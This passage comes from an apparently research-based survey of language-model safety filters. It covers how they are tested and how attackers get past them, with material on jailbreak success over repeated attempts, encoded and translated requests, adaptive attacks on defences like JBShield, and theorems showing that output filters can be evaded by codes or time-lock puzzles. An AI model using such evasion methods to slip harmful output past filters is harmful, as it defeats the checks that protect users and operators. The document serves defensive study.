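Testers found about half as many vulnerabilities per query in the exchange classifier as in the older system, but the comparison is uncertain because they found so few. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities instead of two.

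The two-stage version reduces computation by running a small classifier on everything and passing only the most suspicious tenth or so to a larger one. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the model's internal states as input. Since the model has already computed those states, the probe adds almost no computation. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over several consecutive tokens so that one odd token wouldn't get a whole answer marked as harmful. TrajGuard averages its scores for a similar reason.

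The final system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the original exchange classifier, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on real traffic. In 1,700 hours of attempts, no one found a strategy that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert testers outside the paid programme did find such strategies for the earlier two-stage version, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

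These are the developer's own figures, and they cover only one group of dangerous subjects. They aren't attack success rates, so they can't go in the table with the research systems. But the testers were trying to beat this specific system, which is much harder to withstand than a fixed list of old prompts.

### One attempt or many

Most figures for the research systems describe one attack at a time, but a real attacker can try again or switch attacks. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, show how much the number of attempts can matter. They count a request as jailbroken if any attempt succeeds within a fixed limit. As a baseline, they sent each of 100 harmful requests repeatedly without any jailbreak. This table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer at least once.

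| Model | Within 5 attempts | Within 15 | Within 36 | Within 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |

The model samples a new answer each time, so a request that fails once may succeed later. Luo and Han don't report the success rate for a single attempt. If every request were equally likely to succeed on each try, Vicuna's 58% success rate within five attempts would correspond to about 16% per attempt.

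Repetition helps much less against the better-protected models, but switching to another type of attack can help a great deal. Within 36 attempts, the most effective type, which disguises the request, succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4. (Newer models resist better. In pilot tests, the attacks almost never worked on the leading commercial models.)

With TrajGuard running on Llama-2, 12 attacks succeeded on 2% of requests on average. But the most successful attack worked on 10%, and the 12 success rates add up to 29%. Someone who tried all 12 attacks on every request would therefore succeed on between 10% and 29% of requests, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same ones. On Vicuna, the average is 5% and the range is 16% to 59%.

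### Before, during or after decoding

Luo and Han also compared defences at different stages under the same limits on attempts. They tested guards that block prompts, prompt changes that remind the model to be safe, and guards that check the finished answer. They left out decoding-time defences because they wanted methods that work without access to the model's weights. The reductions in this table are averages over five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the quality scores come from ordinary requests to three other models.

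| Stage | Best single defence: fall in attack success | Change in answer quality | Best combination: fall in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt guard | 80% | −10% | 95% | −12% |
| Changed prompt | 18% | −7% | 31% | −14% |
| Output guard | 71% | −7% | 88% | −9% |

WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, was the best single defence for both prompts and output. It stopped somewhat more attacks when it read the prompt than when it read the output, but it also reduced answer quality more. Combining stages worked best. Two prompt guards, a safety reminder and three output guards together reduced attack success by 97%.

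The recommended combinations also worked on newer models. On GPT-5.4-mini, the three-stage defence stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also rejected 7.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest. A much smaller pair of prompt guards reduced attack success by 90% and rejected only 1.2% of those questions. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, so none was designed to get past these guards.

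No equally broad comparison includes decoding-time defences yet. TrajGuard was tested against guards that read only the prompt, and ProbGuard's tests gave every guard just ten tokens of the answer, so neither shows whether intervening during decoding stops more attacks than having a strong guard read the finished answer. Acting earlier may help mainly by saving time and letting the operator show users text as the model writes it.

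### Encoded requests and answers

Some jailbreaks disguise the request using a cipher, computer code, another language or an image, and the AdaptiveGuard tests already showed that a guard can do badly against these. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested guards on ten types of jailbreak, several of which used encoding. The share of unsafe prompts that Llama Guard caught fell by 24 percentage points to 57.65%.

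The first remedy recognises a few common encodings and translates the prompt into plain English before the check, which raised the defence rate to about 76%. The second trains a small set of added parameters on jailbreak prompts, which raised it to 91.67%. Using both gave 92.09%, so decoding added only 0.42 percentage points to the result from training alone. Decoding also works only for encodings the system has tools to reverse.

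Decoding a prompt can make detection worse. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 kinds of encoding on models that accept both text and images. When the harmful request was inside an image, a text-only guard blocked none of the attacks. Transcribing the image for the guard raised the share blocked to between 67% and 90%.

Requests disguised as computer code had the opposite result. Guards blocked 97% of harmful requests in plain text and 43% of the same requests written as code. When the protected model first restated the code in ordinary language, the guards blocked only 18% to 27%. The restatement apparently lost some of what made the request recognisable. In a related test with images, transcribing the request directly kept 80% of its important words, while restating it kept 40%.

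Zhang and colleagues also found that, even with the strongest guard and the decoding step, at least one of the 11 encodings worked for 68% to 70% of requests. A single encoding worked about a quarter as often on average, a gap similar to the one in the TrajGuard results. Checking both the original and the decoded text lowered the share of requests with at least one working encoding to between 43% and 69%. But with most guards, the system then refused 83% to 91% of a set of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones.

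Encoded answers would probably cause a similarity filter even more trouble than prompts do, but this is an inference, because Dong and colleagues did not test any. An encoder trained on ordinary sentences has little basis for placing an enciphered insult near its plain English version. The enciphered text's embedding would mostly reflect its unusual characters, so its similarity to every plain-text example would be low and the filter would accept it. LLMSafeGuard would also postpone its next check, because it uses low similarity as a sign of safety.

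TrajGuard's results suggest that internal states are more useful against encoded requests, because the model has to work out what a request means before it can answer. With its original judge, TrajGuard only reduced the success rate of cipher attacks from 29% to 14%. When the researchers replaced that judge with a guard trained on similar attacks, the rate fell to about 7%. This suggests that the internal states had often correctly signalled an attack, but the original judge cleared it because it couldn't recognise the encoded text as harmful.

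Attackers who use encoding tend to get worse answers, because models reason less well when they have to disguise what they write. In a test by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 32% and 49% under two encoding attacks. The loss varies with the encoding and may be smaller for more capable models.

The operator of a similarity filter could store encoded copies of the examples, but each cipher, language or code format would need its own set. Decoding the candidates before comparing them would be more general, although the filter would have to recognise the encoding from a fragment and repeat the work for up to 40 candidates at every check. The filter could also reject anything that doesn't look like ordinary language, but this would block legitimate requests for computer code.

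## What happens when the attacker adapts to the filter?

Most tests in the previous section used a fixed list of published jailbreak prompts. An attacker who adapts to the defence usually does much better. A similarity filter would probably be easy to adapt to, because it bases every decision on a single number and consistently misses certain kinds of text. Dong and colleagues did not test LLMSafeGuard against an adaptive attack, so the evidence comes from other defences and from theory.

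### What an attacker can learn

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only a model's final text, those who also see its probabilities, and those who know everything about the system. It also matters whether the attacker can tell that a similarity filter has blocked something.

An attacker who can only repeat attempts sees finished text that has passed the filter, so a harmful answer shows them one wording that the filter accepts. They learn little from a harmless answer, because they can't tell whether the filter rejected harmful text or the model never proposed any.

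An attacker who can see that the filter has blocked an answer learns that the model wrote something close to a stored example. LLMSafeGuard mostly hides this information because beam search replaces rejected candidates without telling the user, although an unusually slow answer might reveal a rejection. Refusing after the first rejection would stop far more harmful text, as the earlier example showed, but it would also reveal each rejection. The operator can make these rejections harder to recognize by wording the filter's refusals the same way as the model's own. Displaying the similarity score would be much worse because it would show the attacker how close the text came to the threshold.

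An attacker who knows the encoder, the examples and the threshold can run the filter on their own computer to check its decision on any text. The operator can't monitor or limit this testing. This is realistic for LLMSafeGuard, because its code, dataset and standard threshold are public. But users control only the prompt, so the attacker still has to get the model to write the text.

Keeping the set of examples private would help, but it is a weak secret. Security engineers normally assume that attackers know a system's design, so they rely on a key that nobody can guess. Common insults are easy to guess, so an attacker could build their own large collection. Text that is unlike everything in that collection is probably unlike most of the private set too.

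### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that a filter misses 2% of harmful texts and that each miss is independent of the others. The chance that it catches 100 harmful texts in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

This counts only attempts in which the model writes something harmful. If the model refuses nine times out of ten, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 18%.

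Misses are rarely independent. At the other extreme, the filter might always miss the harmful answers to 2% of requests and always catch the rest, in which case 100 attempts at a request would be no better than one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They give each request its own probability of success per attempt, *θ*, and assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, *α* and *β*. The share of requests that succeed at least once in *N* attempts is then

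$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^N\big] \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation holds for large *N*. A small *α* means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so extra attempts help less. (One remark in the paper gives the opposite interpretation, but the formula supports this one.)

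In this invented example, the average success rate per attempt is always 2%.

| How success varies between requests | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has the same chance | 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| Somewhat uneven (*α* = 0.4, *β* = 19.6) | 2% | 15% | 52% | 80% |
| Very uneven (*α* = 0.1, *β* = 4.9) | 2% | 11% | 27% | 42% |
| 2% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

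The figure of 87% is therefore the highest possible for an average of 2%, and any variation between requests lowers it.

The outcomes of repeated attacks on a similarity filter would depend strongly on one another. Standard beam search gives the same answer to the same prompt, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed prompt. The filter's misses also follow a pattern, so a prompt that elicits implied insults could succeed almost every time. The first success may take longer than the simple formula predicts, but the attacker can then reuse the prompt that worked.

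Feng and colleagues also measured the effect of repeated attempts directly, testing three types of attack on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B with 159 harmful requests. After 1,000 attempts per request, between 72% and 100% of requests had succeeded at least once, depending on the attack, the model and the classifier that judged the answers. The best attack on a single attempt was not always the best over many attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack started behind another but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

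Some of those successes may be the judge's mistakes, which also accumulate. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success across 1,000 harmless answers.

Testing every request 1,000 times takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used the formula to predict the result from 100 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success rate as exact, was off by 12 points. It assigns a zero chance of success to any request that fails in all 100 attempts, although some of these requests succeed in later attempts.

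### Accounts and monitoring

Limits on use can make repeated attempts much harder without making the filter more accurate. Suppose the operator closes an account after its fifth blocked answer. If misses are independent, each account has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, of getting a harmful answer past the filter before it closes. To restore the 87% chance that comes with 100 attempts, the attacker needs 20 accounts.

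However, rejections by a similarity filter would be poor grounds for closing an account, because LLMSafeGuard also rejected many candidates after sentence openings that were not attacks. The operator would need better evidence, such as a guard model's assessment of the whole conversation.

Monitoring also helps after the filter misses a harmful answer. An operator who finds the answer can add it to the demonstration examples, which makes the same prompt harder to reuse, but the attacker may only need a new prompt that produces different wording.

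### What adaptive tests have found

Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) examined the JBShield defence in more detail. JBShield measures two signals in a model's internal state, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its developers had reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings on Llama-3-8B. An attack designed against JBShield succeeded 46% of the time on average across five settings, and 53% in the strongest. The attack still succeeded 44% to 64% of the time after JBShield was recalibrated with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt.

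Those rates leave out requests for which the attack failed to produce a usable prompt. In the strongest setting, it produced usable prompts for 88 of 100 requests and succeeded on 53% of those, or 47 requests. Its success rate over all 100 requests was therefore 47%.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the model's internal state aligns with a direction associated with refusal, at three layers and five tokens. It compares these 15 numbers with those from 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, and flags any prompt that is unlike both groups. When the attacker knew every detail of RTV, the best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

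That is a large improvement, but RTV has serious weaknesses. The researchers set its threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, while Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of real exchanges. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught 81% of the prompts designed to beat JBShield, down from 100%. RTV also caught only 58% of jailbreak prompts that another language model had rewritten in fluent English, compared with 77% for JBShield. An attacker could use prompts of that kind. All the experiments used one model, and the search for adaptive attacks stopped after 600 steps per request.

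The reason RTV resisted the adaptive attack probably doesn't apply to a similarity filter. To get past RTV, a prompt must suppress the model's tendency to refuse while keeping the internal state similar to that of a harmless prompt, and these goals conflict. A similarity filter creates no such conflict, because an insult can become less like the stored examples and remain just as insulting.

Anthropic's final system also did well against people trying to beat it. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and that it took 30 hours to find. At the earlier two-stage system's rate, that many attempts would have produced 1.7, so the improvement may be due to chance. But both results show that a defence can stay hard to beat under sustained human effort.

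### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

One objection to adaptive tests is that they assume far more computing power and patience than most attackers have. Luo and Han, for example, limited the number of attempts in their tests because real queries cost money and increase the risk of detection. A defence that makes attacks more expensive or riskier may deter most attackers even if an expert can eventually beat it.

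Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether the defences work, not how much computation it takes to break them. They accept that a defence can rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but argue that a few days of work on ordinary graphics processors doesn't provide that kind of protection.

Both positions are reasonable, and which matters more depends on the harm. An operator who wants fewer insults in a chat service can benefit from a filter that stops casual attempts. But if the output could help someone kill many people, a single determined attacker is enough to cause disaster. Expert attackers can also publish their prompts, which lets people with little skill or money use the results of an expensive search.

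Attackers who rely on repetition alone don't need unlimited resources either. In three of the cases Feng and colleagues tested, reaching a 95% success rate took 223 to 484 attempts per request. Software could make that many attempts quickly unless the operator limited use.

### Why the output alone is not enough

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of a model's output from the output alone. Suppose a user and a model share a code in which "The weather is lovely today" stands for a harmful instruction. A filter that sees only this sentence can't tell whether it is a remark about the weather or a coded message.

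The proof generalises this example. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code on request, that the filter doesn't know which code the user has, and that a coded text is as unacceptable as the original if the user can decode it. Every harmless text decodes to a harmful one under some code. So a filter that must block every text with a possible harmful meaning has to block everything, and the only other consistent rule is to allow everything.

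The theorem concerns what a filter can guarantee, so a filter could catch 95% of harmful answers in plain English without contradicting it. The assumption about the model is also strong, because real models make mistakes when they encode text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect tools that run code to help models encode text more reliably.

They also say the theorem doesn't cover filters that read the prompt or the model's internal states. Anthropic's exchange classifier avoids this limit because it reads the prompt, which may contain the instructions for the code. The theorem applies directly to LLMSafeGuard.

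For computer programs, Glukhov and colleagues use Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore can't correctly identify every harmful program a model might write. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so strictly it doesn't apply to real computers. But judging what an unfamiliar program will do is also hard in practice, and antivirus software is useful even though it can't do this perfectly.

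### Harmless pieces

A user can also ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. The functions in a malicious program, for instance, may each have ordinary uses. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a filter that checks one answer at a time can't detect what the user plans to do with it. This problem remains even if the filter classifies every answer correctly.

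Even if a filter allows only two different answers, each answer can carry one bit of information, such as a yes or no, so enough answers could in principle convey any text. But at eight bits per character, a 2,000-character text would take 16,000 answers, and an operator who limits or monitors accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

The more practical version requires the user to know which pieces they need and how to combine them. Someone who already knows this may gain little from the model, and a beginner may not know what to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the danger varies by case and recommend ordinary security measures, such as monitoring users and restricting what they can access. If all the pieces appear in one conversation, an exchange classifier may detect them as the model puts them together. Detecting pieces spread across separate conversations would require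 a system that compares a user's activity over time.

### Filtering as a computational problem

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that filtering can also be impossible because the filter has too little computing power. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve.

The standard puzzle asks for the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2^*t* is divided by *n*, the product of two secret primes. Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody can find the primes. Without the primes, the only known method is to start with *r* and square *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't speed this up. For example, if *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, squaring ten times and keeping only the remainder each time gives 16. Someone who knows the primes can divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024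 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder of 4, and immediately calculate the answer as 2⁴ = 16.

The main theorem says that if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, one can construct a language model and a set of harmful prompts such that a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The harmful instruction is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

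Another theorem extends the argument to output filters, including those that read the prompt and use more computing power than the model. It therefore covers exchange classifiers, unlike the argument about codes. For any model, there is a second model whose answers have harmful consequences, and no practical filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers.

That theorem defines "harmful" in a way that limits its relevance to toxic text and dangerous instructions. An imaginary judge, which stands for an answer's real-world effects, solves the puzzle and decides how harmful the answer is. Like the filter, an ordinary reader without the secret primes couldn't find the hidden content. This might describe a business plan whose harmful consequences nobody can foresee, but insults and dangerous instructions do harm because people understand them. Ball and colleagues themselves say that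 output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

They also concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, someone stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts (programs that manage digital money) that had once seemed theoretical. Such cases are a good reason to take the theorems seriously, but the theorems prove only that some models can defeat external filters, not that today's models can. The conclusion that external filters can't make AI systems safe holds only if safety means a guarantee for every possible model.

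The theorems about codes and puzzles don't explain the similarity filter's most likely failures, such as passing the remark about the dog. A stronger classifier could correct that mistake without breaking any code or solving any puzzle.

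## How are these filters tested, and what do the results show?

Researchers usually test a filter for toxic output by having a model continue sentences many times and scoring the results automatically. They test a defence against jailbreaks by sending harmful requests to a chat model and having a judge decide whether each answer is harmful. Both kinds of test rely on automatic scorers, which make enough mistakes to change which method looks best. LLMSafeGuard did well in a toxicity test, but Dong and colleagues did not test it against jailbreaks.

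### Twenty-five continuations per prompt

The standard toxicity test comes from RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API to score the toxicity of sentences from web pages from 0 to 1, then took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that range so that the set would contain enough toxic text. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. For each prompt, a model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens by top-p sampling, and Perspective scored each one. A score above 0.5 counts as toxic.

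The test has two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. If the highest scores for three prompts are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and the toxicity probability is two thirds.

The ban on offensive words described earlier lowered GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity only from 0.75 to 0.68 for toxic prompts. For innocent prompts, it lowered the toxicity probability only from 48% to 43%, so most of the toxic continuations did not depend on a listed word.

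The best decoding method in the comparison was PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal states as it writes. It lowered the toxicity probability for toxic prompts from 88% to 49%. But PPLM took 14 seconds per text instead of 0.2, so Gehman and colleagues sampled only ten continuations per prompt. With more continuations, a model has more chances to write something toxic. If the 49% comes from ten continuations, the figure for 25 could be anywhere from 49% to 81%, which was the word ban's result.

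### What an average hides

Text from LLMSafeGuard had an average toxicity score of 0.124 in Dong and colleagues' test, but models with the same average can differ in how often they write toxic text. Suppose every text from one filtered model scores 0.124, while 10% of the texts from another score 0.9 and the rest score 0.038. Both models average 0.124, but the first never writes anything that counts as toxic, while 20 independent texts from the second include at least one toxic text 88% of the time. With 25 texts per prompt, the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.124 for the first model and 0.84 for the second.

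The average alone doesn't show which of these models LLMSafeGuard resembles. The measures from RealToxicityPrompts would, but they need several different texts for each prompt, and standard beam search always returns the same one. A tester could instead score every candidate in the final beam or write several versions of each prompt.

### Automatic scores and human judgement

A DeepMind experiment shows how well a simple filter can do on this test. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had a 1.4-billion-parameter model write a complete text and used a separate classifier to score its toxicity. If the score was below 0.01, the system returned the text. Otherwise the model wrote another, up to four in all, and the system returned the lowest-scoring text if none passed.

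The first two rows of this table come from Gehman and colleagues and the others from Welbl and colleagues. Each pair of figures gives expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Innocent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75, 88% | 0.51, 48% |
| GPT-2 with the word ban | 0.68, 81% | 0.48, 43% |
| DeepMind's model | 0.72, 87% | 0.47, 44% |
| The same with the filter | 0.42, 31% | 0.25, 5% |
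| The same with the filter and strictly filtered training data | 0.28, 8% | 0.20, 1% |

The filter alone did much better than the word ban. It compared whole texts, used a trained classifier and had a very strict threshold, so a similarity filter might not do as well.

Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate 300 texts from each version of the model, with at least three raters per text. The raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, and on average they ranked the methods in mostly the same order as the automatic scores did. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

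This happens because a scorer still flags some harmless text after the toxic text is gone. Suppose a scorer catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If 30% of a model's texts are toxic, the scorer flags about 29%, and nearly all of those are toxic. If a filter lowers the true share to 1%, the scorer still flags about 4%, and three quarters of those are harmless. Any further improvement in the score could then come from avoiding harmless text that the scorer wrongly flags, such as sentences about gay people.

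Text length matters too. Welbl and colleagues found that 20-token texts often gave too little context to judge, and that cutting a text at a fixed length could shorten a harmless word into what looked like an obscenity. People and Perspective agreed more often on longer texts. Both problems should have affected Dong and colleagues' 50-token texts less.

Perplexity can also miss a serious fault in a filter. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least *ε*, it can't raise the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by more than

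$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n},$$

where *n* is the length of the text. Imagine a filter that accepts only 1% of texts about actresses and all other texts. For texts of 100 tokens, the limit is 4.6/100 = 0.046, so perplexity rises by less than 5% even on the texts about actresses. An operator who looked only at perplexity would think that the filter had done almost no damage.

### A scorer that changes and will soon close

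Comparisons between toxicity tests from different years are unreliable because Perspective's model has changed, often without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent the RealToxicityPrompts sentences through Perspective again in February 2023. The texts were the same as in 2020, but the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (They call this a 49% reduction, but their counts give 46%.)

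Rescoring the output of 37 models in HELM, a public comparison of language models, changed the result on its main toxicity measure for only 13 of them. But this caused 24 changes in the ranking, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Such changes can make a new method look better than an older one when it is actually worse. UDDIA, a detoxification method, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332, but the same texts scored 0.236 when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them a few months after publication. A new method that scored 0.28 on the later version would appear to beat UDDIA's published result, even though UDDIA does better on that version. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend rescoring the old texts in any comparison.

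Perspective is still running as of October 2026, but Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will close after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. From January, nobody will be able to repeat LLMSafeGuard's toxicity test with the original scorer or score a new filter's output in the same way.

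For *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new scorer with Perspective, but not to score new texts. For new tests, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or fixed versions of open classifiers calibrated against those labels. They don't think any existing tool fully replaces Perspective. With OpenAI's moderation service, for example, the underlying model can also change while its name stays the same.

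They also explain why a Perspective score is hard to read as a probability. Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a collection of texts, half of which were toxic. If the adjustment was perfect, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in that collection. Where only one comment in 100 is toxic, the same score would mean a chance of about 8%.

### When examples, prompts and scores share a source

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and they report that some used it circularly. Researchers labeled training data with its scores, trained a classifier or a safer model on those labels, and then evaluated the result with Perspective. If Perspective misses implied hate, a model that learned from its labels will miss it too, and the final test will not show the error.

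A similarity filter could have the same problem even without training. Its operator might take demonstration examples from one of Jigsaw's public comment collections and prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues selected with Perspective, then score the output with Perspective. All three would then reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. A good result would show that the filter removes text that Perspective scores as toxic, but a kind of insult missing from Jigsaw's data could pass the filter and also receive a low toxicity score.

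Welbl and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a separate classifier for their filter, but they trained it on Civil Comments, whose toxicity labels also come from Jigsaw, so it was not fully independent. Their human ratings were a more independent check.

### Harmful requests and a judge

A jailbreak test starts with a list of harmful requests. HarmBench's test set has 400, grouped by type of harm, and JailbreakBench has 100. The tester turns each request into one or more jailbreak prompts, sends them to a chat model with the defence on, and gives the answers to a judge.

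Some JailbreakBench requests may be poor tests. Luo and Han found that newer models sometimes answered them even without a jailbreak, possibly because the developers' current policies allow those requests.

The simplest judge looks for standard refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success. StrongREJECT, a newer scoring scheme, has a language model decide whether the answer is a refusal and rate how specific (*s*) and convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

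$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal always scores 0. An answer with 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests and had three judges evaluate the answers: a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and the language model Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions. Any score above 0.5 from Qwen3 counted as a success. These are the average attack success rates for three types of attack and for all eight:

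| Type of attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful attack according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

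The results for the other attacks are harder to interpret. The classifier flagged none of the answers to the fictional scenarios as harmful, while Qwen3 flagged answers to more than a third of the requests. Without human labels, there is no way to tell which was more accurate.

The number of attempts changed the ranking as well. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request was 32 percentage points ahead of the fictional scenario when it could collect up to 25 answers per request and the scenario got only one. When each could collect at most five, it was 50 points behind. (The change also reduced the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack could run, so the limit on answers may not explain all of the difference.)

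### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest recent check against human judgement. The researchers ran five attacks on four models and collected human ratings for 6,642 answers that a first judge had labelled harmful. By their counts, people considered 5,205 of them harmless, though the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

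The judges may be more accurate on ordinary answers. One judge had already labelled every answer in this set harmful, so the set probably contained far more confusing cases than usual. One of the attacks also produced up to 10,000 answers per request, which gave the first judge many chances to make a mistake. Because people did not rate the answers that this judge had labelled safe, the study can't show how many harmful answers the judge missed.

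The researchers suggest correcting an attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. If a judge reports a success rate of 40% and people confirm half of its "harmful" verdicts, the corrected rate is 20%. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add harmful answers the judge missed, so the true rate could be higher.

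Judges can do much better under other conditions. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the labels from Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges in the previous study, matched those of human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers. All five errors were harmless answers labeled as harmful, so the judge slightly overstated the attacks' success. The sample was small and came mostly from one set of experiments, so the judge may not be as accurate elsewhere.

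Even new judges disagree with one another. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two of them gave attack success rates about 30% apart on each of two models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between judges on individual answers, so it reports results under several judges. Using several judges is sensible, but it doesn't replace a human check, because the judges can share a mistake.

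Harmless framing can also lead a judge to misclassify a harmful answer. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested this by adding such framing to harmful answers without changing the harmful part. General chat models acting as judges changed their verdict in 57% to 100% of cases, while a classifier trained for the task did so in at most 6.7%. A defence that makes the model add warnings or expressions of reluctance could therefore appear to work without removing any harmful content. SafeDecoding sometimes made a model decline and then comply, and a general chat model might misjudge that kind of answer.

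### Guard models that are too sure

Many jailbreak tests use a guard model as the judge, and some systems use one as the defence. Either way, the user has to decide how confident the guard must be before accepting its verdict. This works best if the guard is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. They sorted each guard's verdicts into groups by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

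$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here *B*ₘ is one group of verdicts and *N* is the total number of verdicts. If a guard gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 with 70% confidence and gets 65% right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points. The weighted average is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

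The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 points for prompts and 11.4 for responses. Several guards, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. WildGuard classified jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8% (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms), but its probabilities were misleading, with a calibration error of 34.9 points.

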